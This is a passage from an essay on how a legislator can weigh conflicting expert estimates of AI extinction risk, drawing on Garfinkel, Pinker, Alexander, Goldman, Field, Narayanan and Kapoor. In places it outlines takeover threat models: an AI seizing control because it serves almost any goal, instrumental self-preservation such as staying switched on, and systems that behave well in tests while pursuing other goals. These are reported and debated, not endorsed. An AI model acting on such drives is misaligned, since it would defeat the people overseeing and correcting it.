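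Now let them answer aloud, one after another. Each gives the answer that the earlier answers and her own work together favour, and follows her own work if the two sides balance. If the first two people agree, the third will go along with them even if her own work points the other way, because it's two against one. So will everyone after her. If the first two disagree, their answers cancel out and the next pair starts afresh. The whole group ends up following the first pair that agrees. Both members of a pair are right with probability 0.6² = 0.36 and both are wrong with probability 0.4² = 0.16, so the group is right with probability:

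0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) ≈ 69%

Economists call this an information cascade. Everyone in the line after the first pair answered sensibly and improved on her own 60%, but the work of nearly all of them was lost. To avoid this, Alexander suggested that people might act on the experts' view without changing their own estimate, so that others don't count the same opinion twice. A legislature could follow this advice by having several members read the arguments and write down their conclusions before hearing each other's.

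### Garfinkel and the classic arguments

Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gave one of the most careful re-examinations of the case for worrying about AI in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). The classic arguments come mostly from Yudkowsky's essays and from *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In outline, someone builds a system that soon becomes far more capable than people. Its goals differ from people's, and it takes control because control helps with almost any goal.

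Garfinkel doubted that a single system would leap so far ahead. AI systems had been taking over human tasks bit by bit, and he expected them to become more general and independent gradually too. By the time one system could do everything a person can, many others would already outperform people at most tasks. Engineers would probably have already seen the same safety problems cause smaller failures. He didn't think this settled the matter, since governments have had plenty of warning about climate change and still haven't dealt with it.

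Garfinkel also criticised the argument that, because most possible goals would give a powerful AI system reasons to do harm, the systems people build will probably have such goals. He compared this to reasoning about aeroplane windows. Each window can be open or closed, and only one of all the combinations has every window closed, yet nobody expects airlines to fly with windows open. The likelihood of a harmful design depends on whether the process that produces the technology tends to select safe ones.

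A third step is that human preferences are too subtle to write down, so machines will fail to grasp them. Garfinkel pointed out that nobody can write down exactly what makes a face recognisable either, yet machine learning systems recognise faces well. More generally, he thought the classic arguments relied on vague concepts such as "optimisation power" and on toy thought experiments, which may be weak evidence about real systems.

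Defenders of the classic arguments have replies to some of this. A system could understand what people want and still pursue something else, as a fraudster does with his victims. An engineer also can't see a trained system's goal as easily as she can see an open window. If training rewards only behaviour that looks good, it may not select for good goals. Garfinkel's objection still leaves the legislator better off, because she can now ask a machine learning researcher, "Does your training method select for safe goals, or only for safe behaviour during tests?" That is much easier to answer usefully than "What is your p(doom)?"

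Garfinkel didn't conclude that the risk was negligible. He supported expanding AI safety research, which he considered neglected and among the best ways to improve the long-run future. But he complained that people were changing careers and donating millions of dollars based on arguments that few sceptics had examined in detail. He found the newer arguments more plausible, but some existed only as recent blog posts.

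His example is a little discouraging for the legislator. He had studied physics, mathematics and philosophy and had worked on AI's long-run effects for years, but he produced a list of weak steps with no probability attached. She could still use his list without repeating his work.

### Garfinkel on Yudkowsky's forecasts

Two years later Garfinkel argued that people should give Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more weight than those of other established researchers. In spring 2022 Yudkowsky had published an essay suggesting that humanity was almost certain to die soon. The essay contained few new arguments but had a large effect on readers, and Garfinkel took this as a sign that they were deferring to Yudkowsky.

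Garfinkel's evidence was a list of Yudkowsky's past predictions. As a young man, around 1999, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to threaten human extinction within about a decade. Soon after, he thought his own small team had a substantial chance of building smarter-than-human AI by about 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he was confident that AI progress would be sudden and concentrated in one project, without needing enormous computing power. Garfinkel also thought Yudkowsky had treated early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive when they still had serious gaps.

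Critics objected that one could make any bold thinker look bad by picking out his mistakes. One AI safety researcher replied that people with cleaner records mostly hadn't made big claims, often because they hadn't come up with the important ideas. He thought a mixed record comes with doing original work, and that Yudkowsky is mainly valuable for showing others which ideas to take seriously. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative, but thought readers could infer little from this about whether the risk was 5% or 99%, since the first person to take a theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it's true.

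Garfinkel later conceded that his examples were plausibly a biased sample. He had called them cherry-picked, but hadn't explained that they were the first that came to mind after he read a lot of old material and formed a bad impression. He also said that he had barely weighed Yudkowsky's long experience with the subject against his failed predictions, so the main conclusion lacked support, and that he might drop one example about the theory of rational agents. He still thought the record suggested a bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions. The nanotechnology forecast seemed especially relevant to him because it so closely resembles Yudkowsky's current one.

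The concessions seem right. Because the list doesn't count Yudkowsky's successes, it can't show how often he is wrong. It does show that he has been very confident and wrong about similar subjects, which is a reason to discount his near certainty more than his arguments. Garfinkel doesn't recommend relying only on your own reasoning either. He said that if he had ten hours to form a view on some use of nanotechnology, he wouldn't try to learn the chemistry while ignoring the people who had already thought about it.

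### How well people judge for themselves

Psychologists have found that people give their own opinions too much weight even on trivial questions. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger (2000) had participants answer factual questions, such as the dates of historical events, then showed them someone else's answer and let them revise. Participants moved towards the advice, but would have been more accurate if they had moved further. Yaniv and Kleinberger argue that this happens because people know their own reasons but not the adviser's.

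Giving too much weight to your own estimate does far more harm when the adviser is more accurate than you are. Suppose a person gives her own estimate 70% of the weight and an adviser's 30%, and their errors are independent. If they are equally accurate, the error variance of her final answer is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 times that of her estimate alone, against 0.50 with equal weights, so she loses little. If the adviser's errors are typically half as large as hers, she should keep only 20% of the weight, which would bring the variance down to 0.20. Keeping 70% leaves it at 0.51, more than twice as high.

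People may discount experts' views less if the experts show their reasons. That supports reading the experts' arguments, provided the reader gives them a fair hearing.

Nicholas Light and colleagues (2022) studied people who reject a scientific consensus on subjects such as vaccines, genetically modified food and evolution. They asked participants how well they understood an issue and then tested what they knew. The strongest opponents of the consensus tended to rate their understanding highest and score lowest, so feeling that you understand an issue is poor evidence that you do. The finding applies only partly to AI, because the study chose subjects on which scientists largely agree, and there is no consensus on p(doom) that people could wrongly reject.

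Specialists have a version of the same problem. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019) uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for when experts in one field judge questions in another where they lack expertise. Linus Pauling, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, promoted large doses of vitamin C on evidence that medical researchers found unconvincing. Trespassers know enough to feel competent without noticing what they are missing. Ballantyne adds that many questions belong to several fields at once, so almost anyone who answers them trespasses somewhere. This applies to AI catastrophe, because a machine learning researcher who estimates its probability is also guessing about security, economics and politics. The problem of trespassing counts against amateurs who feel sure of themselves. But since the recognised experts are also amateurs on parts of the question, it lowers the standard that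 other amateurs have to meet.

### An evening at Harvard

Most people who examine the arguments about AI will do so briefly, and a Harvard talk in March 2026 gives some idea of what happens when they do. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Soares and Kestin wrote up the results together, so Soares helped to study his own persuasiveness.

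About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. The mean estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 went up. Kestin and Soares break the changes down by how much people had already heard about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change (percentage points) |
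|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't just catching up with everyone else. Newcomers also gained the most confidence, 0.8 points on a five-point scale compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Only two of the self-described experts changed their estimates, which is too few to support any conclusion about that group.

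The audience had chosen to come, and Kestin and Soares warn that some may have felt pressure to agree with the talk afterwards. The study had no second audience that heard a sceptic, so it can't separate learning from persuasion. Newcomers might have moved just as far the other way after an hour with a sceptic. Nobody knows the right answer, so we can't conclude that listening made them less accurate. But a legislator who has attended one good talk should be wary of her new confidence and hear the other side before she votes.

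### Pinker and Alexander

In autumn 2026, Scott Alexander and Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, publicly presented the two sides. Neither is an AI researcher, though Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI exterminates humanity in one of the endings. Their disagreement goes back several years. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Aaronson (2022) recalls a round of emails that year in which Pinker was more struck by the blunders of the language model GPT-3 and Alexander by its abilities.

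On 20 September 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", and set out his arguments in writing instead. Alexander soon replied with a long letter.

Pinker argued that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow from animals to people to all-knowing machines. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever the philosophical difficulties, and that his argument requires only that later systems keep improving until they surpass people. He cited research in which one general factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI systems' benchmark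 scores. He also mentioned a 2017 spoof, co-written by Garfinkel, which purports to prove that machines can never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

Alexander has the stronger argument on this part. He could point to occasions since 2019 when Pinker doubted that language models would improve much, and they improved each time. Pinker has admitted that he underestimated them, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report. But very capable AI is only one step towards extinction, and the correlation between benchmark scores doesn't show what such a system would try to do.

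Pinker had addressed that step in a 2019 email, which the biologist Jerry Coyne posted on his blog (Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on "Enlightenment Now"* (2019)). He wrote that a machine told only to make paperclips might wreak havoc, but that no one would ever build one for that reason, and that even his food processor has a safety guard. In the same email he accused an opponent of appealing to authority, then said that most AI researchers dismissed the threat. His engineering argument depends on developers being careful, and according to the Chinese report, he now admits that he didn't expect AI companies to release products so recklessly. The admission weakens his general reason for expecting adequate safeguards, though it doesn't make the paperclip machine any more likely.

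Steven Pinker also objects that people who worry about AI build long chains of reasoning and add "one dubious assumption after another", as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). If a catastrophe requires six steps and a reader gives each a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the total is 53%. At 70% per step it's 12%, at 50% it's 1.6%, and at 30% it's 0.07%. Moderate differences on each step can therefore reproduce most of the range of expert opinion. Someone who worries about AI can reply that there may be several routes to catastrophe, so the chance of any one chain understates the total. Either way, a legislator who multiplies her own guesses shouldn't take the product very seriously. She will learn more by finding the one or two steps on which the two sides differ most.

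Pinker (2026) continued the exchange in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which turned to Alexander's own forecasts. *AI 2027* had treated 2027, by then about six weeks away, as the single most likely date when it was published, though Pinker acknowledged that the median forecasts were somewhat later. An uneventful 2027 would count against the predicted timing, but it would count less against the predicted danger, because the machines in the scenario don't kill everyone until 2030.

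Pinker and Alexander are closer on policy than their tone suggests. According to the Chinese report, Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight and human control. Alexander, who put the chance of extinction at 20% in June, wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down. The legislator could vote for independent oversight even if she agreed with Pinker about everything. The case for a slowdown depends much more on whether Alexander's 20% is roughly right.

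## The case for choosing experts by outward signs of reliability

When experts are too divided to follow, a legislator who doesn't trust her own reading of the arguments can still try to work out which experts are more likely to be right. Similarly, a juror who didn't see the crime can find out whether each eyewitness was there and how good their eyesight is. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks whether the public can check scientists and other specialists in a similar way.

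Goldman imagines a novice who hears two apparent experts contradict each other. She has no opinions on the subject that she trusts, so she can't judge the experts' answers by her own, and she has to decide before she could become an expert. He lists five kinds of evidence that might help her: how the two perform in argument, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, what they stand to gain, and how often they have been right before.

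The political philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gave lay people a similar list in 2011. She wanted to know how citizens can vote sensibly on policies that depend on science they can't assess. According to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (Levy, 2024), her answer is that citizens have a "second-order capacity" to tell reliable experts from unreliable ones. Anderson ranks people by training and achievement, from those with a first degree in the subject up to active researchers and winners of major awards, and she says anyone can find these credentials with a simple Google search. She also looks at whether experts are honest, whether they answer their critics, and whether the field agrees. Levy himself thinks such lists fail people when they most need them.

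### Performance in argument

Experts make many claims that a novice can't check, which Goldman calls esoteric. The novice may still notice that one expert replies to every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman treats this as some evidence that the first expert knows more, even though the novice can't tell whether the replies are correct. He is warier of quick, polished replies, because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can seem better informed than they are.

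The letters between Alexander and Pinker suit this test fairly well, because neither man could win by talking faster. A legislator can see that Alexander answered the objection that intelligence isn't a single quantity, without deciding whether his answer works. But both men write for a living and neither is an AI researcher, so she would learn little about who understands the technology from seeing who argued better. She would learn more if a researcher who puts the risk at 0.1% and another who puts it at 10% had to answer each other's objections in writing.

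### When agreement adds nothing

Goldman's second sign is agreement from other experts, but he describes a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A novice who has heard the guru learns nothing more from the followers, even if there are thousands of them and each is as reliable as the guru.

He shows this with a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. Let *H* be the claim and X the first expert. The ratio for X's belief is:

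*P*(X believes *H* | *H* is true) / *P*(X believes *H* | *H* is false)

If a second expert, Y, also believes *H*, the novice multiplies this by a second ratio:

*P*(Y believes *H* | X believes *H*, and *H* is true) / *P*(Y believes *H* | X believes *H*, and *H* is false)

If Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". This is true even if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same whether X is right or wrong.

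Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI model is unsafe. Expert X would call it unsafe 80% of the time if it were unsafe and 20% of the time if it were safe, so the ratio is 4. When X calls it unsafe, her odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. What she should think after Y agrees depends on how Y reached that opinion:

| How Y forms an opinion | Agrees with X if the model is unsafe | Agrees with X if it is safe | Her new probability |
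|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats X | 100% | 100% | 31% |
| Usually goes along with X | 80% | 80% | 31% |
| Checks X's reasoning and catches some errors | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| Runs separate tests as good as X's | 80% | 20% | 64% |

The third line matters for AI because most researchers have heard each other's arguments. Goldman accepts that an expert who learned the case from another can still add evidence, if they looked for flaws and would have objected had there been any. This is a reason to value people like Garfinkel, who went through the classic arguments step by step and still thought the risk deserved more research.

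A reader can apply the test to the warnings of September 2026. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano has worked on AI risk for years, so the fact that he is worried adds little evidence. His belief that the danger is so close adds more if it comes from his own knowledge of recent systems than if it comes from the same posts everyone else has read. Likewise, a sceptical machine learning researcher who dismisses the risk of extinction because everyone in his department does adds no evidence for the department's view.

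The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice could presume experts are independent until she has reason to think otherwise. Goldman disagrees, because people who work in the same field usually share influences even if they have never met. He concludes that a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent. If creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists, he still wouldn't tell a novice to side with the creationists. As the formula for correlated errors also implied, the legislator can't settle anything by noting that the machine learning researchers who answer surveys far outnumber the safety leaders.

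### Who the expert is

Credentials work well when everyone agrees which field a question belongs to. Anderson's ranking puts a professor of machine learning above a graduate student in the same field, but it provides no way to rank the professor against a safety researcher with fewer publications, a superforecaster with no technical training, or an economist.

Goldman defines an expert, in the strong sense, as someone with unusually many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to answer new questions about it. In a weaker sense, an expert only has to know the evidence and what the leading researchers think of it. Nobody can yet show that they are an expert on AI catastrophe in the strong sense. It is easier to test whether someone meets the weaker definition, and Severin Field, then a research fellow in Cambridge, tested part of it.

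Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine learning papers, and got 111 responses. He asked how well they knew certain terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. The answers formed two clusters. People in one thought of AI as a controllable tool. They tended to believe that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always switch them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People in the other thought of advanced AI as an agent that may escape control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5:

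| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

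AGI (artificial general intelligence) here meant AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists. The fourth line shows that the groups disagree about how far current technology can go, as well as how dangerous the result would be.

Many respondents hadn't studied the arguments for catastrophe. One of the best-known is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. According to Field's abstract, 21% had heard of it, but his detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, which leaves 16% who knew a little. Even by these more generous figures, most of these researchers aren't experts on AI catastrophe in Goldman's weaker sense. The safety researchers, though, knew less about some standard machine learning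 methods.

People who knew the safety literature were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always just turn the AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, rather than from disagreeing with it. If he's right, the legislator should give more weight to people who have read the research.

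But people who are already worried may be more likely to read the literature, just as believers are more likely to study theology. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was also modest, at −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

In his own experiment, Field randomly gave participants one of four short readings. Three were warnings about powerful technology, and one was an ordinary news story about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. This fits the idea that worry leads people to the literature better than the idea that the literature makes them worried. It isn't strong evidence, because the readings took less than five minutes and only 87 people got that far. An hour of discussion at the Harvard talk did raise newcomers' estimates.

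The sample also makes it hard to compare the groups. About ten respondents (9%) were safety researchers, and most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship that paid for the survey. Field warns that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Even so, 77% of all respondents, including many who knew little of the theory, agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

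Economists are a different kind of expert, and their views on "AI risk" can mislead a legislator. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly polls panels of economists, and in September 2026 it asked a panel about the financial side of AI. The accompanying article, Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), mentions p(doom) in its first paragraph, but its author, the economics writer Duncan Weldon, then sets extinction aside and turns to overvalued shares and how heavily the economy now depends on AI investment. He cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that this investment will rise from 1.8% of American GDP in 2026 to 2.8% in 2028. Economists are well placed to say how worrying that is. Whatever the panel answered, quoting its members as experts who consider extinction likely or unlikely would be a mistake.

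For some questions, the legislator's choice of group hardly matters. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports forecasts for the American economy from academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and economic growth of 2.5% a year, somewhat above the usual official forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some of the economists pointed out that power plants and data centres take years to build, while others mentioned existential risk as an extreme possibility if AI advances rapidly. Economists can therefore help with part of the question about catastrophe, such as how fast AI could spread, even if they are not the right people to estimate the overall probability.

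### Who gains from a warning

Goldman thinks experts' interests are often among the easier things for a novice to discover. He cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Part of the gap may be because companies chose to fund research on drugs they expected to do well. Still, a reader has good reason to give more weight to a company's study when it finds fault with the company's own drug.

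The warnings of September 2026 are harder to assess. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text, resigned on 8 September. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. Within days, a former colleague of his, a senior safety researcher, publicly put the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%.

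Some people think such warnings are marketing. Weldon notes that cynics can see why AI companies would talk up their technology's power before selling shares to the public. Investors who hear that a product might end the world may conclude that it is powerful enough to do most office work. This is a fair reason to discount a company's official statements, because its chief executive might warn about danger whether the risk was high or low. The warning therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

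It's a much weaker explanation of Coxon's resignation. A company that wanted to impress investors would hardly arrange for a departing employee to call it irresponsible. Public alarm can also cost companies a lot of money if it leads to strict rules, and the L.A. Times reported that policymakers were already hurrying to write some. Coxon seems to have given up money himself, since NDTV reported that he left before he had earned the right to keep his shares. The case of the safety researcher who stayed is less clear. If he owns shares, he could gain from excitement about AI's power and lose from new regulation, and an outsider can't tell which effect is larger.

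People who speak out can be rewarded in other ways. SmarterArticles lists CBS, the BBC, the Guardian and Axios among the outlets that covered the 10% estimate. People who warn about extinction may also win admiration from others who share the fear, and perhaps jobs at organisations that work on the risk. They don't face a hostile public either, since 53% of the 1,770 American adults in an October 2025 YouGov survey already thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity.

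Giving up money is good evidence that Coxon believes what he says. It is weaker evidence that he is right, because followers of failed doomsday prophecies have also given up their jobs and savings. Unlike them, Coxon had worked on the systems he was warning about. Above all, the legislator needs his account of what he saw in that work, which other people could check.

The employees who speak publicly also aren't a random sample. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers. If 100 of them are very worried and each has a 10% chance of going public, she will hear roughly ten warnings. If 500 are very worried but each has only a 2% chance of going public, she will also hear roughly ten. So she can't infer from the number of warnings how common the worry is inside the company. Interviews with employees who agreed to talk have the same problem. An anonymous survey of all employees would be much more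 informative, particularly since the AI Impacts surveys probably under-represent company staff.

Sceptics need the same scrutiny. Field reports that in 2023 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, put the risk below 1%. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which was investing heavily in AI and stood to lose from strict rules. A legislator who discounts the views of Anthropic's employees because fear might attract investors should also discount LeCun's estimate, because reassurance might keep regulators away. In Field's survey, people in industry agreed slightly more than academics that the risks are overstated, but fewer than 20 respondents worked in industry, so the gap could easily be chance.

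Goldman worries even more about biases that affect a whole field, such as a tendency to overstate findings to attract funding, because the novice can't escape them by asking a second expert. On AI risk there are such biases on both sides, so knowing about them helps the legislator weigh particular statements more than it helps her choose a side. She should take it seriously when someone speaks against their likely bias, as when a scientist at a company that opposes regulation warns of catastrophe, or when someone who works on AI risk finds serious faults in the arguments for that risk, as Garfinkel did.

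### Track records

Goldman thinks an expert's past success may be the novice's best evidence. At first, the novice seems unable to use it, because someone who doesn't know enough to answer questions in a field can't easily tell whether an expert's old answers were right.

His solution is that a claim only experts can judge at one time may be easy for anyone to check at another. In 2000, only someone who knew astronomy could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. On that day, anyone in Santa Fe will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a driver who knows nothing about engines can tell whether the car starts after a mechanic has repaired it. If an expert is repeatedly right about such things, and there were many possible answers, luck is unlikely to explain it. The novice can then also place some trust in the people this expert trained or recommends.

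### Levy's objection

Levy accepts that Goldman's signs are relevant and that people already use them to filter out some bad advice. But he argues that in disputes that persist, a novice would need the expertise she lacks in order to apply the signs correctly.

He goes through them one by one, often using climate change as his example. Well-prepared debaters can come across better than real experts. Climate sceptics can admit that most scientists disagree with them and blame groupthink. To judge that charge, a novice would have to know how much climate scientists should rely on each other. All scientists rely on colleagues to some extent, and only an insider can tell when they rely on them too much. Some sceptics also have impressive credentials, such as Frederick Seitz, a former president of the American National Academy of Sciences. Sceptics also accuse mainstream scientists of protecting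 their grants.

Even track records can be hard to judge. Levy cites one estimate that the 2008 recession led to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America, and another that it led to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in richer countries, but other research suggests that overall death rates tend to fall during recessions. A novice can't tell who predicted an event well if specialists disagree about how many people it killed.

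Levy compares a novice who rules on such matters to Ballantyne's epistemic trespassers. He thinks people use the signs to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the main universities will trust their professors, and someone who trusts rival institutions will trust the experts there. Both have checked credentials, so telling them to check more carefully won't help the one whose initial trust was misplaced. He would rather make reliable sources easier to recognise, much as trade associations and stock exchanges helped people do business with strangers.

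His argument applies well to AI, where both sides have distinguished scientists and accuse each other of bias. But it is strongest against a novice who wants to decide which side is right, and the legislator can instead adjust her estimate of how likely the danger is. If she thinks someone like Coxon is twice as likely to give a particular warning when the danger is real as when it isn't, the warning should raise her estimate from 10% to about 18%. She may still have misjudged the ratio.

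Goldman's point about eclipses is the best reply. Levy answers that when a track record is easy to read, people have usually already used it to settle the dispute. This is plausible for climate change, which scientists have argued about in public for decades. It's less convincing for AI, because many experts have only recently made specific predictions, and some of these can be checked each year. Unlike Levy, Anderson thinks people often fail to use the signs of reliability because they are divided along party lines and hear too narrow a range of information. A legislator can help by asking experts on both sides to state what they expect AI systems to do in the next year or two, and to agree on how anyone could verify these predictions.

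Such a record would help her judge who understands how fast AI is improving, if the experts' predictions differ enough to tell them apart. It would help her less in judging who is right about extinction, because an expert could predict every new capability correctly and still be wrong about whether people will keep control of the systems that have them.

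## The case for deciding without relying on the probabilities

The legislator can't decide whose p(doom) to use by checking who has predicted AI capabilities well. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that she shouldn't use anyone's, because nobody has a sound method for producing these figures. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of possible risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

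Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay in autumn 2026, when p(doom) was getting more political attention than ever. In a new preface, they say that the estimates are no more rigorous than they were in 2024. They are concerned that policymakers may mistake a guess about extinction for the result of a tested method. They add that they don't think forecasters intend to mislead anyone, and that they generally approve of putting numbers on forecasts. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts.

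### Where a probability can come from

If Narayanan and Kapoor announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, people would ask for their evidence. They think a forecaster can support a probability with past frequencies, a reliable theory, or personal judgment.

A car insurer estimates a driver's risk from how often similar drivers have had accidents. Those drivers are its reference class, the set of past cases with which it compares the new one. Another insurer might choose a slightly different class and get an estimate that differs by perhaps 20%, which is accurate enough for the business. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock points out that in 2015 one could have compared a Greek exit from the euro with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. For extinction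 by AI, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps anyone estimate whether developers will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Scientists can sometimes use a theory to estimate the probability of an event that has no precedent in human history. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can extrapolate to larger impacts that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin harvests worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is an attempt to estimate how much computing power a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider its assumptions much shakier than those about asteroids,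 and the result doesn't address loss of control.

The remaining basis for the probabilities is personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave for their forecasts, and found speculation instead of the models they had hoped for. One idea was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz similarly says that predictions vary widely "because we are clueless".

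Most forecasts mix the three kinds of estimate, so the division is a little too neat. A researcher can measure how fast AI systems are improving but still has to guess whether people will control them. The final probability is only as precise as its least precise part, though, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has past cases or a tested theory for that part.

### Why good scores don't settle it

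Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't make up for the missing evidence either, because the usual ways of scoring forecasters hardly penalize those who exaggerate rare risks. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives 1% to a one-in-a-million event will almost always receive a penalty of only 0.01² = 0.0001. Under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, the penalty is about 0.01.

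Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who forecast different sets of events. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%. F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing this in the logarithmic scores, and a trillion with the Brier score.

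Let ε be G's minimum, here 0.01. G's answers differ from F's on a fraction ε of events. On those events, G's score is worse than F's by an average of order ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score. Averaged over all events, F's advantage is therefore of order ε² under the logarithmic score and ε³ under the Brier score. The number of forecasts needed to distinguish an advantage from luck grows with the inverse square of the advantage, which gives 1/ε⁴ = 10⁸ forecasts for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ = 10¹² for the Brier score.

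Records can reveal this kind of exaggeration in some cases, so Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that nobody can detect it from them. If F and G answered the same questions, much of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough under the logarithmic score. Gross exaggeration can be tested more simply. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, either the forecaster was unlucky or 1% was too high, because accurate forecasts would produce this result only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). By asking enough questions about rare events, the organisers of forecasting contests could therefore catch people who habitually give 1% to one-in-a-million events, but they still couldn't show that someone had made the same mistake about AI.

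The logarithmic score is much harsher on people who underestimate rare risks than on people who overestimate them. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score and can never recover. Narayanan and Kapoor think this encourages people who are unsure to report a number near the top of their range. If a forecaster finds 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% equally plausible, the score rewards her for reporting the average, 3.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the middle value, 0.1%, may be closer to what people usually mean by a belief.

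For a decision, though, the average is the right number, because the middle value hides the one-in-three chance that the risk is 10%.

### Reasons the public can examine

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Philosophers call this requirement public justification. A government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, unlike someone who gives odds on a horse race, because people are free to turn down a bet.

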